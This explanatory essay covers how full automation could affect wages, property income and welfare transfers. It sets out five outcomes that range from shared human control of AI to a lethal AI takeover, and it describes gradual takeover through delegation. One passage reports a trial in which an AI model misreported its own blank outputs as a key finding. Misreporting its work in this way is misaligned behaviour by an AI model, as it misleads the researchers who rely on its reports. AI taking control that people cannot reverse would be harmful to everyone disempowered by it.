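# Full automation of human labour when advanced AI stays under human control and when it does not

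## Full automation, human control and the five possible outcomes

Full automation is the state in which machines can do every economically valuable task, including physical work, at least as well and as cheaply as people. No economy has reached it. Most households today live mainly on wages, which employers pay because the work is worth something to them. If machines did the same work for less, employers would lose that reason to pay people, who would then need some other claim on what the economy produces. Which claims would last depends on whether people still control the machines, how many people share that control and, if nobody has it, whether people can survive alongside them.

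The definition concerns what machines can do, so a country could reach full automation and still employ judges, priests and footballers, because the law reserves the job for a person or because customers want a person in it. Transformative AI is AI that could bring about full automation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sets a slightly higher bar, requiring machines to outperform people in every such task without help. The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually refers to something less capable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and he thinks Anthropic's newest model is "almost" there. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, so AGI in this sense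 could arrive without full automation.

In mid-November 2026 machines are some way from full automation of computer work and a good deal further from it in physical work. The most useful measure for computer work is a test that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Remote Labor Index*. AI systems attempt 240 real freelance jobs, which took people 29 hours on average, and professionals judge whether the result is as good as the freelancer's. The best system passed 2.5% of them in October 2025. By the middle of 2026 the leader stood at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, partly because the testers had also given the models better supporting software. On 10 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen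 af* (2026). None of the jobs involves manual work, talking to the client or months of effort, so this figure is not the share of all remote work that AI can do. Anthropic reports more impressive results in programming. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the company says Fable 5.2 produced a prototype operating system in eight days, starting from an empty folder and coordinating more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents. Yet AI systems still often fail the programming jobs in the freelance test, and when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the ordinary work of the research institute Epoch AI, none met the standard for an employee. In physical work, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96% of the time at picking metal brackets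 out of bulk bins and setting them in order on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. This was a proof of concept, and DeepMind disclosed neither the length nor the number of the trials, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Away from the factory, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the same model took down a hanging cup and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from zero for the earlier model. The improvement is rapid, but these success rates are still too low for a paid cleaner.

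### What sets a wage

A production function gives an economy's total output for each combination of inputs. A simple version is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour (hours of human work). The marginal product of labour, ∂F/∂L, is the extra output from one more unit of work. In a competitive market it sets the wage w, because an employer who pays more loses money on the last hire and one who pays less loses the worker to a rival. The labour share, wL/Y, is the fraction of total income that people earn by working.

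Suppose a bakery's flour is free, ten bakers make 1,000 loaves a day, and an eleventh raises output to 1,060. The marginal product is 60 loaves, so each of the eleven earns the value of 60 loaves. Wages total 660 of the 1,060 loaves, a labour share of 62%, and the rest goes to whoever owns the ovens and the shop. If better ovens double output to 2,120 loaves and raise the marginal product to 80, every baker earns a third more, but the labour share drops to 42%. The labour share can therefore fall while wages rise, and many arguments about automation wrongly take a fall in one as proof of a fall in the other.

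A new machine can raise or lower wages, depending on whether it complements workers or substitutes for them. Ovens complement bakers because an extra baker is worth more when there are more ovens. A robot that does a baker's entire job is a substitute. If it costs 20 loaves a day to run, no owner will pay a baker more than 20 loaves a day for the same work.

AI still mostly complements office workers rather than replacing them, at least on the evidence of *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The study graded AI models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, by the standard applied to the staff. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, which the study counts as failure because somebody has to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, a model capped the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the blanks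 as a key finding about the systems under study. People who can catch such errors become more valuable when they work with AI. But on one task, a basic chart, the first attempt was good enough most of the time. Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work, so AI has begun to replace people in making charts. AI research may fall somewhere between complementing and replacing people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports an estimate by the testing organisation METR that AI speeds up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, potentially up to 3. That is a large gain in speed, but it doesn't show how many researchers the company could do without.

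Growiec and Prettner build the distinction into their production function, which replaces capital and labour with hardware and software:

Y = F(X, S), with X = F₁(K, L) and S = F₂(H, Ψ)

Hardware X performs physical actions and consists of machines K and human muscle L. Software S is the information that tells the hardware what to do, and it comes from human thinking H and digital programs Ψ. Hardware and software are complements, since neither produces anything without the other. People and machines are substitutes within hardware, but within software they are substitutes only if machines can do every thinking task. If some essential tasks still need a person, human thought remains a complement to everything the machines do and limits how much the whole economy can produce. The last few per cent of tasks therefore matter out of proportion to their number, and workers could earn very high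 wages even with 95% of tasks automated.

Investment can multiply accumulable factors of production, such as computers and robots, but not fixed ones, such as land. Human labour is much more like land, because a rich country can double its data centres in a few years but not its workforce. Since industrialisation, machines have multiplied much faster than workers, and the scarcity of workers has held wages up. Full automation ends that scarcity, because investment can multiply the robots and data centres that do the same work. Wages can then fall while output grows rapidly, and high returns go to the owners of whatever remains scarce, perhaps land, energy or certain minerals.

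### Three ways to claim a share

Somebody receives the output in any case. People can claim part of it in three ways: wages, property income (from owning capital, land or company shares) and transfers (payments that require neither work nor ownership).

| Channel | Examples | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | A nurse's salary, a plumber's fee | Demand for human labour: someone gains by hiring a person when a machine is on offer |
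| Property income | Dividends, rent, interest | Enforced ownership: whoever holds power upholds the owner's title |
| Transfers | A state pension, a basic income | A responsive government: it can collect part of the output and has a reason to pass it on |

Full automation directly reduces the demand for human labour. It leaves shareholdings, land titles and tax systems in place, so some economists imagine people living comfortably on income from what they own. But people who own nothing would get no property income, however rich the economy, and governments that now fund transfers largely by taxing pay would have to find the money elsewhere. Both property income and transfers also depend on courts and governments that can still enforce their decisions, which is why human control of AI matters.

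### Control, alignment and lethality

Human control means people can use firms, courts and governments to direct, correct and stop AI systems and to decide who gets what those systems produce. Loss of control, or AI takeover, means AI makes the decisive choices and people can no longer reverse them.

An AI takeover could be a coup, but Growiec and Prettner also count the case in which people voluntarily give up their power to decide. A firm may want to keep its managers in charge, but its rivals let AI make decisions faster and at lower cost and take its customers, so it does the same. Every firm faces this pressure at once, and so do armies, where Growiec and Prettner think it is perhaps strongest. This process ends with AI running the economy, without any violence. Delegation alone is not takeover, though. A pension fund that lets an AI choose its investments is still in control if it can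 dismiss the AI tomorrow. It loses control when dismissal is no longer a real option, and quite possibly no one would notice when that happened.

Alignment is a separate question from control. An AI is aligned if it pursues what is good for people. A misaligned AI need not be hostile or conscious to do damage; a conflict over energy or computing power is enough. People can control a misaligned AI as long as they can catch its errors and switch it off, and an aligned AI can hold power that nobody can take back. Growiec and Prettner call this last case "cornucopia", in which AI runs a fully automated economy to maximise long-run human welfare. They add the demanding condition that the AI be corrigible, meaning open to having its goals corrected when they prove wrong. Corrigibility matters because the first description of human welfare will contain mistakes, and after a takeover people could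 not force a correction.

An AI that obeys its owner exactly may still be very bad for everyone else.

Finally, lethality concerns whether people survive. Growiec and Prettner use "doom" to cover both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose the ability to influence how they are governed and how resources are used. This grouping suits a paper about existential risk but is too coarse for a question about income, because disempowered people still need food, and their supply depends on how the AI uses the land. Human control does not guarantee survival either, since people can use perfectly obedient machines to kill. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this danger but leave it out of their calculations.

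### The five outcomes

1. Control shared widely. People direct AI through institutions that answer to most of the population. Wages may dwindle, but property income and transfers can both work, since voters are able to tax the owners of the machines and to protect their own holdings.

2. Control held by a few. AI obeys, but it obeys a government, a company or a small group on which most people have no hold. Outsiders who own shares keep their income for as long as the group honours those shares, and transfers come at its pleasure.

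3. A benevolent takeover. AI decides, nobody can reverse its decisions, and it pursues what is good for people. They live on what it allots them, which amounts to a transfer from a government they cannot vote out. Old property titles count only if the AI chooses to respect them.

4. An indifferent takeover that people survive. AI pursues ends of its own and people go on living, perhaps because removing them costs more than it yields, perhaps because they still have something to trade. Any of the three channels might persist in some reduced form. None has to.

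5. A lethal takeover. Human life ends, whether the AI intends that or simply uses up the energy and materials on which people depend. No channel is left, and nobody to use one.

Growiec and Prettner's decision tree has similar branches, but it puts all human control in one branch, regardless of who holds it.

Societies could move from one of these outcomes to another, but some moves are easier than others. Shared control can narrow into control by a few, and a revolt or reform might widen it again. A benevolent AI that cannot correct its goals may become indifferent or lethal. People who still have control can give it up at any time, either deliberately or through a long series of business decisions that each seem sensible. After a takeover of any kind, they can no longer regain control simply by choosing to.

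## Wages, profits and output when people stay in control

If people keep control of AI, and all income from the machines belongs to some person, company or government, full automation will probably end wages as a livelihood and make people as a group far richer than they have ever been. Total income equals total output. If machines multiply output by 40, people's combined income also rises 40-fold, even if every wage falls to zero, because people receive that income as owners of the machines.

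This claim is about the total, and a country can become 40 times richer while most of its households own almost nothing. Economists also disagree about how far wages would fall, and a few doubt that the total must rise.

### Wages in a race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, split all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, which amounts to full automation. They prefer to measure complexity by the amount of computation a machine needs, which often has little to do with how hard the task feels to a person. Walking across rough ground, for example, takes a machine far more computation than adding up a column of figures. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. This level rises as computing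 power grows.

The tasks are complements, so when machines take over one more of them, plentiful capital replaces scarce workers in that task, output rises, and the work that only people can do becomes more valuable. But the displaced workers compete for the tasks that remain. For a given amount of capital, wages rise at first because the gain in output outweighs this competition, then fall as automation continues and the competition becomes the larger effect.

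The more capital the economy has, the later wages fall. Labour stops being scarce once machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is capital and L is labour, in comparable units. With as much capital as labour, that share is half of all tasks. With ten times as much, it is 91%. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour and strong complementarity, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%, starting when machines do about 83% of tasks. The last human tasks therefore protect wages only while there is enough capital to keep labour scarce. By the same formula, wages could stay high at 95% automation only with more than 19 units of capital for every unit of labour.

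Beyond that point the production function becomes Y = A(K + L), where A is productivity, K is capital and L is labour. A worker now does the same job as a unit of capital, so each earns A. The wage has fallen to the return on a unit of capital, but it is still above zero.

Saving changes the outcome over time because it funds new machines, which make the remaining human work scarcer again. If the supply of harder tasks never runs out, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up, and wages fall to A and stay there. If the supply of tasks does run out, more saving can't raise wages, because no tasks remain that only people can do.

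Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. They took their dates for full automation from the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Grows about 2% a year | Grow almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Growth speeds up to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
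| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | The same take-off, but earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows as capital accumulates | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The starting values in the simulations imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output. After full automation the wage is 0.5, so workers lose nearly two thirds of their pay. Output grows about 18% a year, doubling roughly every four years. This growth rate follows from the values assumed for productivity, saving and depreciation, and is not a forecast. The finding that wages fall is more robust than the size of the fall, because at full automation wages drop to the return on capital however much people save.

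In this model, a single household does all the work and owns all the capital. It loses most of its wage but still becomes enormously rich. This result supports optimism about full automation, but the model leaves out households that work and own no capital.

Wages could also recover. If AI automates research as well as production, productivity (A) keeps rising, and a wage equal to A rises with it. Korinek and Suh find that wages can then grow ever faster alongside output, though labour's share of output still shrinks.

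### A worker's pay as the price of computation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar end point by asking what it costs to run a machine that replaces a particular worker. His definition of AGI is slightly weaker than full automation. Computers must be able to do all economically valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power (compute), but some work may need too much compute to be worth automating. He also assumes that the world's stock of compute grows without limit.

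Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing without either more of that work or an unlimited rise in its price. Growing food, producing energy and moving goods are likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

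Now let compute grow while the number of workers stands still. Any bottleneck left entirely to people holds back everything else, so the value of that work climbs until it pays to spend compute on it. Sooner or later computers take part in all bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to reproduce all human work, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, people and computers multiplied each other's output. Here they merely add up, and a worker contributes exactly the compute that he or she saves.

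A worker's wage is set by what the chips and energy needed to replace them could earn elsewhere. If the compute that could replace an accountant would earn $40 a day doing something else, the accountant earns $40 a day. People in supplementary jobs that computers have not taken over earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise employers would replace them. Human wages therefore have a ceiling, while the stock of compute, Q, can grow without limit. The labour share can be no larger than H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows.

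Restrepo puts a human brain at perhaps 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together at about 10^21. If reproducing a person's work uses as much compute as a brain does, eight billion people still supply thousands to millions of times as much compute as all existing computers, and the stock of compute would have to double between 13 and 23 times to match them. A labour share near zero is a long-run result and need not follow soon after the first AI that can do everything.

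Restrepo also holds that average wages would end up higher than before AGI, whereas Korinek and Suh's simulated wages end far below their starting point. Part of the difference may come from whether "before AGI" means an economy with no automation or the economy of 2026. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is A both with no automation and at full automation. In between, scarcity raises wages above A, and workers lose that increase when automation is complete. In the simulations, the increase makes up most of their pay.

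### Why land could push wages below subsistence

Restrepo's model and the basic version of Korinek and Suh's both leave out fixed factors such as land. When Korinek and Suh add one that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and drop to the return on capital after about 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario, where some tasks always need a person. The fixed factor makes further investment steadily less worthwhile, so automation at any speed eventually outpaces capital accumulation.

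Barnett takes this argument further in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AI that can replace a worker in every job has the same effect on the labour market as a huge rise in the number of workers. If capital grows more slowly than this workforce, each worker has fewer tools and produces less. Railways and factories are much harder to double than the world's computing power. AI could help to build them faster, but land would still be scarce once there were enough of them. Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations and limited farmland kept wages near subsistence for thousands of years.

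In that older economy, when wages fell too low to feed people, the population shrank and wages recovered. AI workers remove this floor on wages, because their numbers keep growing as long as a wage covers their electricity and hardware, which may cost much less than keeping a person alive.

As an illustration, let output be Y = A·L^0.5·K^0.3·W^0.2, where A is productivity, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. The exponents are the shares of income, so if output is initially 100, workers earn 50, owners of capital 30 and landowners 20. If AI multiplies labour and capital by 100 while land and productivity stay the same, output rises by a factor of 100^0.5 × 100^0.3 = 100^0.8, or about 40.

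| Income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human wages | 50 | 20 |
| Earnings of AI workers | 0 | 1,971 |
| Capital income | 30 | 1,194 |
| Land rent | 20 | 796 |
| Total output | 100 | 3,981 |

Labour income is 40 times as large, but 100 times as many workers, human and artificial, share it, so each human wage falls to about 40% of its old level. The rent on a plot of land rises 40-fold. A day's pay therefore rents only a hundredth as much land as before, which matters because growing food takes land.

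Yet people as a group need to own very little to break even. All income other than human wages comes to 3,961, and 80 of that, about 2%, brings their total back to 100. If people own all of it, they are 40 times richer than before. This is why the optimistic case is so strong as long as AI remains somebody's property. Owners could lose nine tenths of the new income through waste, bad luck or theft, and people would still be far ahead. But people who only broke even would struggle to afford food, housing and anything else that takes up much space, because an income of 100 now rents a fortieth of the land it once did.

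Better technology could prevent the fall in wages. In the example, productivity A would have to rise 2.5-fold to restore the old wage. If AI workers and capital both doubled every year, A would have to grow by about 15% a year to hold wages steady. That is far faster than any economy has managed, though none has had millions of AI researchers. Barnett finds it plausible that innovation will keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. He doesn't think such innovation can last, because productivity growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

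Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are his personal odds and don't come from a model. The limits to innovation are a better reason to expect such low wages in the very long run than in the next century, since Barnett himself thinks technology is still far from those limits. For wages to fall that far within 20 years, AI workers would have to multiply much faster than factories and power stations, and too fast for research to make up the difference. That could happen, but diminishing returns alone don't show that it will.

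### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many people respond to all this with the theory of comparative advantage, which is correct but implies very little about the level of wages. According to the theory, even if machines are better at everything, people will still be relatively better at something, and both sides gain if they specialise and trade.

In an invented example, a machine can make 100 lamps or 100 chairs in a day, and a person can make 1 lamp or 4 chairs. The machine is better at both, but the person has a comparative advantage in chairs, because the time it takes to make one lamp would produce 4 chairs for the person and only 1 for the machine. Working alone, the person could make 1 lamp a day. By making 4 chairs and trading them at close to the machine's rate of one chair per lamp, the person could get nearly 4 lamps.

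If the machine costs $10 a day to run, it can make a chair for 10 cents. Nobody will pay more than that for a chair, so the person's 4 chairs bring in 40 cents a day. If the machine's cost falls to $1 a day, they bring in 4 cents. At either cost, the person still does better by specialising and trading than by making lamps alone, but earns too little to buy lunch.

The theory compares trading with not trading. It doesn't compare wages after AGI with wages today or with the cost of food. Barnett is right that the theory is consistent with any wage above zero. Even people who don't trade need land and tools, which those without property may be unable to afford once land rents have risen 40-fold.

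Restrepo explains why machines will not specialise in other work and leave whole industries of bottleneck work to people. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the small country can specialise, but the large one usually produces both goods because its partner cannot supply enough. The large country's own costs then set the price of each good. Human workers are in the small country's position when they trade with a vast, growing stock of compute.

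### Work that customers want from a person

A better reply to the pessimists is that machines may never be perfect substitutes, because customers partly value having a person do the work. A parent may want a human teacher even if software teaches better, and football fans don't want to watch robots. If this demand survives, human work remains scarce however many machines there are, and rising incomes push up wages for it.

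People would need to spend only a small share of their income on human services to keep total wages at their old level. In the land example, total income after automation is 3,981. If people spend 1.3% of that on services they will accept only from a person, human workers earn as much as the old wage bill of 50. If they spend 5%, wages are four times their old level, though workers can rent only a tenth as much land with them as before. A modest preference for services from people, if very rich customers keep it, could raise wages more than almost any change in technology.

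A machine that does most of a job well and some of it badly is also an imperfect substitute. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calls the parts done badly weak links, and points out that desktop computers have about 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive. Like the last unautomated tasks in Growiec and Prettner's model, weak links are a good reason to doubt that wages will crash soon, though by definition none remain at full automation.

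Restrepo argues that a good enough AI can make up for the lack of a "human touch". He doubts that many patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, had complete information about them, was available at any hour and never tired. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked warmth. He concludes that a preference for people only increases the compute needed to replace them, which raises the ceiling on wages but does not remove it.

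The disagreement is over whether customers would eventually switch to a machine that was good enough and cheap enough. If they would, Restrepo is right and human wages stay bounded. If some customers want a human priest or chess opponent and would count any machine as a different product, his premise fails for those jobs, and their wages can grow with customers' incomes. Switching seems likely in medicine and accounting, but less so in religion and sport. Nobody knows how a very rich society would divide its spending between these two kinds of work, though 1.3% is a modest requirement.

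The law could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and calculate what would happen if a government held automation back to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year scenario, the government would step in after year 14, and wages would then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100% of what the economy could have produced. That is a huge loss to accept for keeping people in work, when a small share of that output would support them without jobs.

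### Could controlled automation make people poorer?

Every argument so far has been about who gets the output, on the assumption that automation raises the total. Some economists dispute that assumption. In *Robots Are Us*, first circulated in 2015, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues built a model in which smart machines can, "under the right conditions", leave everyone worse off in the long run.

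Robots can leave each generation with a poorer economy than the last, despite better technology, because they reduce what young workers earn and save. In an overlapping-generations model, people work when young, save part of their pay and live on their savings when old. Suppose, purely for illustration, that young workers earn 50 and save a fifth of it, so that 10 goes into the buildings and equipment that the next generation will work with. If robots cut their pay to 30, they save only 6. The older generation, which owns the robots, earns higher profits but spends them. The next generation therefore starts out with less capital, earns less and saves less in turn.

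Korinek and Suh's household never faces this problem, because it lives for ever and saves out of profits as well as wages. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who saves. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) used a related model in *Robots* and found that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low, when customers readily switch between goods that robots can make and goods they cannot, and when traditional capital is an important complement to labour. In some versions of the model, small advances reduce long-run welfare while large ones raise it. If that holds more generally, this kind of impoverishment is a greater danger on the way to full automation than after it. Both papers conclude that the right redistribution can prevent the loss, which for Sachs and colleagues means redistribution between generations.

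Saving is also decisive in a more recent model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, the gap between those two growth rates depends on how saving responds to automation, and households that live hand to mouth suffer substantial losses. The economy grows at either rate, so the model doesn't support the claim that the whole economy shrinks.

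Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, attribute a loss to lower customer spending rather than a lack of savings. In their model, several identical firms sell in the same market, and each decides what fraction of its jobs to automate with AI. AI does a job more cheaply than a worker, but each additional job is harder to automate. Laid-off workers recover only part of their income and buy less. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in this market. A firm that automates keeps everything it saves on wages, while its rivals bear most of the resulting fall in sales.

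The spending lost with each automated job is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, η is the fraction of it that the worker recovers through a new job or benefits, and λ is the fraction of income that workers spend in this market. With N firms, each bears only ℓ/N. The illustrative values in the March 2026 version put the cost of AI at 30% of the wage, λ at 0.5 and η at 0.3. Automating a job then saves a firm 0.70 of a wage and destroys sales worth 0.35 of a wage. With seven firms, the one that automates feels only 0.05 of that loss. If the cost of handing over jobs rises at the rate the paper assumes, every firm automates 65% of its jobs, although all of them would make more money if they all stopped at 35%. The excess wipes out about three quarters of the extra profit that automation could have brought, and workers' income ends up 28% lower than it would have been with restraint.

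Firms automate too much even when they foresee the damage, because each does best by automating regardless of what its rivals do. An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason. More competition increases the excess automation because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it causes, while a monopolist would not automate too much at all. Better AI also increases the excess, as every firm tries to use it to take customers from the others and those efforts cancel out.

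This result is limited by how the model treats output and owners' spending. In the basic model a firm produces the same quantity whether people or machines do the work, so sales, profits and wages fall but the supply of goods does not. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow AI to raise output, they acknowledge that prices fall and that their measure understates what people can buy. The treatment of owners matters even more. Owners may spend profits outside the modelled market, on yachts or more data centres for example, and that spending also creates demand. If they spend some of their profits in the same market, the excess automation shrinks but doesn't disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard a single market as a cautious assumption, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But owners also spend across industries, and a one-market model omits that too.

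Their argument does have the merit that data could confirm it. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so if profits fell across an industry with many competitors just as it replaced its workers with AI, the fall would be hard to explain with the usual models. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for this effect in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They concede that layoffs are not yet large or fast enough for it to show.

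## How obedient AI could still leave most people powerless

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted and output grew 40-fold, most people could still end up with no income of their own and no way to demand one. Ownership of capital is already very unequal, and once capital earns all the income, the gaps can widen without anybody cheating. Governments and companies would also stop needing ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need has been a large part of their reason to treat people well.

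### When capital earns all the income

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that without heavy government redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

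So far, machines have needed people to run them, so when the rich save and buy more machines, each machine earns less and each worker earns more. This has partly offset the effect of their saving on inequality. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which Trammell and Patel cite, suggests that they are, at least in the US economy. Robots that need no workers would make capital and labour gross substitutes. Owners could then keep adding robots without reducing their own returns very much, and capital's share of income, historically 20 to 40% in rich countries, would rise towards 100%.

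Income would then follow wealth, which is much more unequal than income is today. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth, and about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. For future incomes, 0.75 is too low a guess, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses aren't used to make robots or chips. Company shares would gain far more than houses. The right-hand column below divides the 3,961 of non-wage income in the land example according to who owns US shares.

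| US households by wealth | Share of household-owned public stock, 2023 | Property income if all capital had the same owners |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 2,139 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 1,545 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 238 |
| Poorer half | 1% | 40 |

People as a group need only about 2% of the new non-wage income to break even, so the poorer half's 1% is worth having. But 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and most of them are presumably in the poorer half. A minority of that half would therefore collect nearly all of the 1%, and the rest would get nothing.

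Unequal ownership need not become more unequal. If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and had no windfalls or disasters, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income would settle at around 0.95. That would already be far above the highest national figure on record, 0.63 for South Africa in 2014. In practice, saving and returns differ. If a family starts with wealth W₀, earns a return r and saves a fraction s of what it earns, then after t years it has

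Wₜ = W₀(1 + sr)ᵗ

If the return on wealth is 20% a year, a family that saves 80% of its income grows its wealth by 16% a year, and one that saves half grows it by 10%. If they start level, the first is five times as rich as the second after 30 years and about 200 times as rich after a century. The second family's wealth still grows 17-fold in the first 30 years. But a family that starts with no wealth (W₀ = 0) stays at zero whatever the return, because it has no wage to save from.

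Large investors also have access to better investments. Mostly only founders, early employees and large investors can own shares in private companies, which held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. New founders have kept the list of the very rich changing, but that source of turnover disappears when AI starts the companies.

Drago and Laine (2025) discuss this loss of turnover in *The Intelligence Curse*. Talent is hard to buy today because it is scarce, investors often can't recognise it, and many gifted people care more about their work than their pay. But an owner with enough chips could make any number of copies of an AI researcher and set them to work on anything. A venture capital fund could run hundreds of start-ups without finding a single human founder. People with capital could then get results without hiring talented people, and talented people without capital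 would lose their main way of catching up.

Countries would face the same problem. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because imported machines and know-how make their underused workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, this kind of growth ends, and Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly proportional to their initial capital per person. Oil and minerals would be of limited help, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. A country that shared its AI wealth perfectly among its citizens would still leave out people in other countries.

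*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, calls an economy with no labour income a "knife-edge". Before the economy reaches that point, workers still matter and ordinary economics still applies. This is a good reason not to expect runaway inequality next year, but it doesn't refute a claim about full automation. The reply is stronger if customers keep wanting human teachers and priests, because even a modest wage would allow a family with no capital to save.

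### Why governments and employers look after people

According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people either bring in money or can threaten the organisation's power. A government funded by taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they help its citizens produce more. A technology company serves free meals because its programmers could leave for a rival. When AI does the work, the government and the company no longer earn back what they spend on these benefits.

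This argument holds even where people still prefer a human worker. Parents may well want a human teacher, but a government has little financial reason to fund schools for children who will never earn a taxable income. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for budgets that start to look like Saudi Arabia's, where oil brings in 75% of revenue.

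Armies have given people leverage too. Drago and Laine borrow an example from the paper *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, in chariots, and dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Mass infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. An army of AI-controlled weapons could reverse this change, since a ruler would no longer need thousands of people to agree to fight. Drago and Laine acknowledge that cheap drones might instead help rebels beat an established army.

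Well-meaning leaders would also face pressure. If one country taxes its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income and its rival spends the same money on more data centres, the rival may pull ahead. How much this matters depends on how close the competition is, and Drago and Laine give no estimate.

### Evidence from oil states

The closest thing to a real test is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and so depends little on its citizens' work and taxes. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence, because untapped minerals give the state no income, and the World Bank passage they quote mentions a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule, which would impoverish even a country without minerals.

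*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) makes a much better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, most people remained in abject poverty, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

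Eibl and Hertog think oil rulers keep the money by default and share it only when they fear an organised mass movement that wants to take over the central government. Separatists don't have the same effect, because better clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own country, and rulers usually send soldiers instead. Oil also makes it easier to pay for both welfare and security, whereas a poor government often has to choose.

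They tested this idea across many countries by estimating how threatened states would have developed without the threat. In the 15 years after a threat to the central government began, oil-rich states had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than oil-rich states that faced no such threat, and more equal access to health care and education. The results for primary schools were mixed. Oil-poor countries showed no similar benefit.

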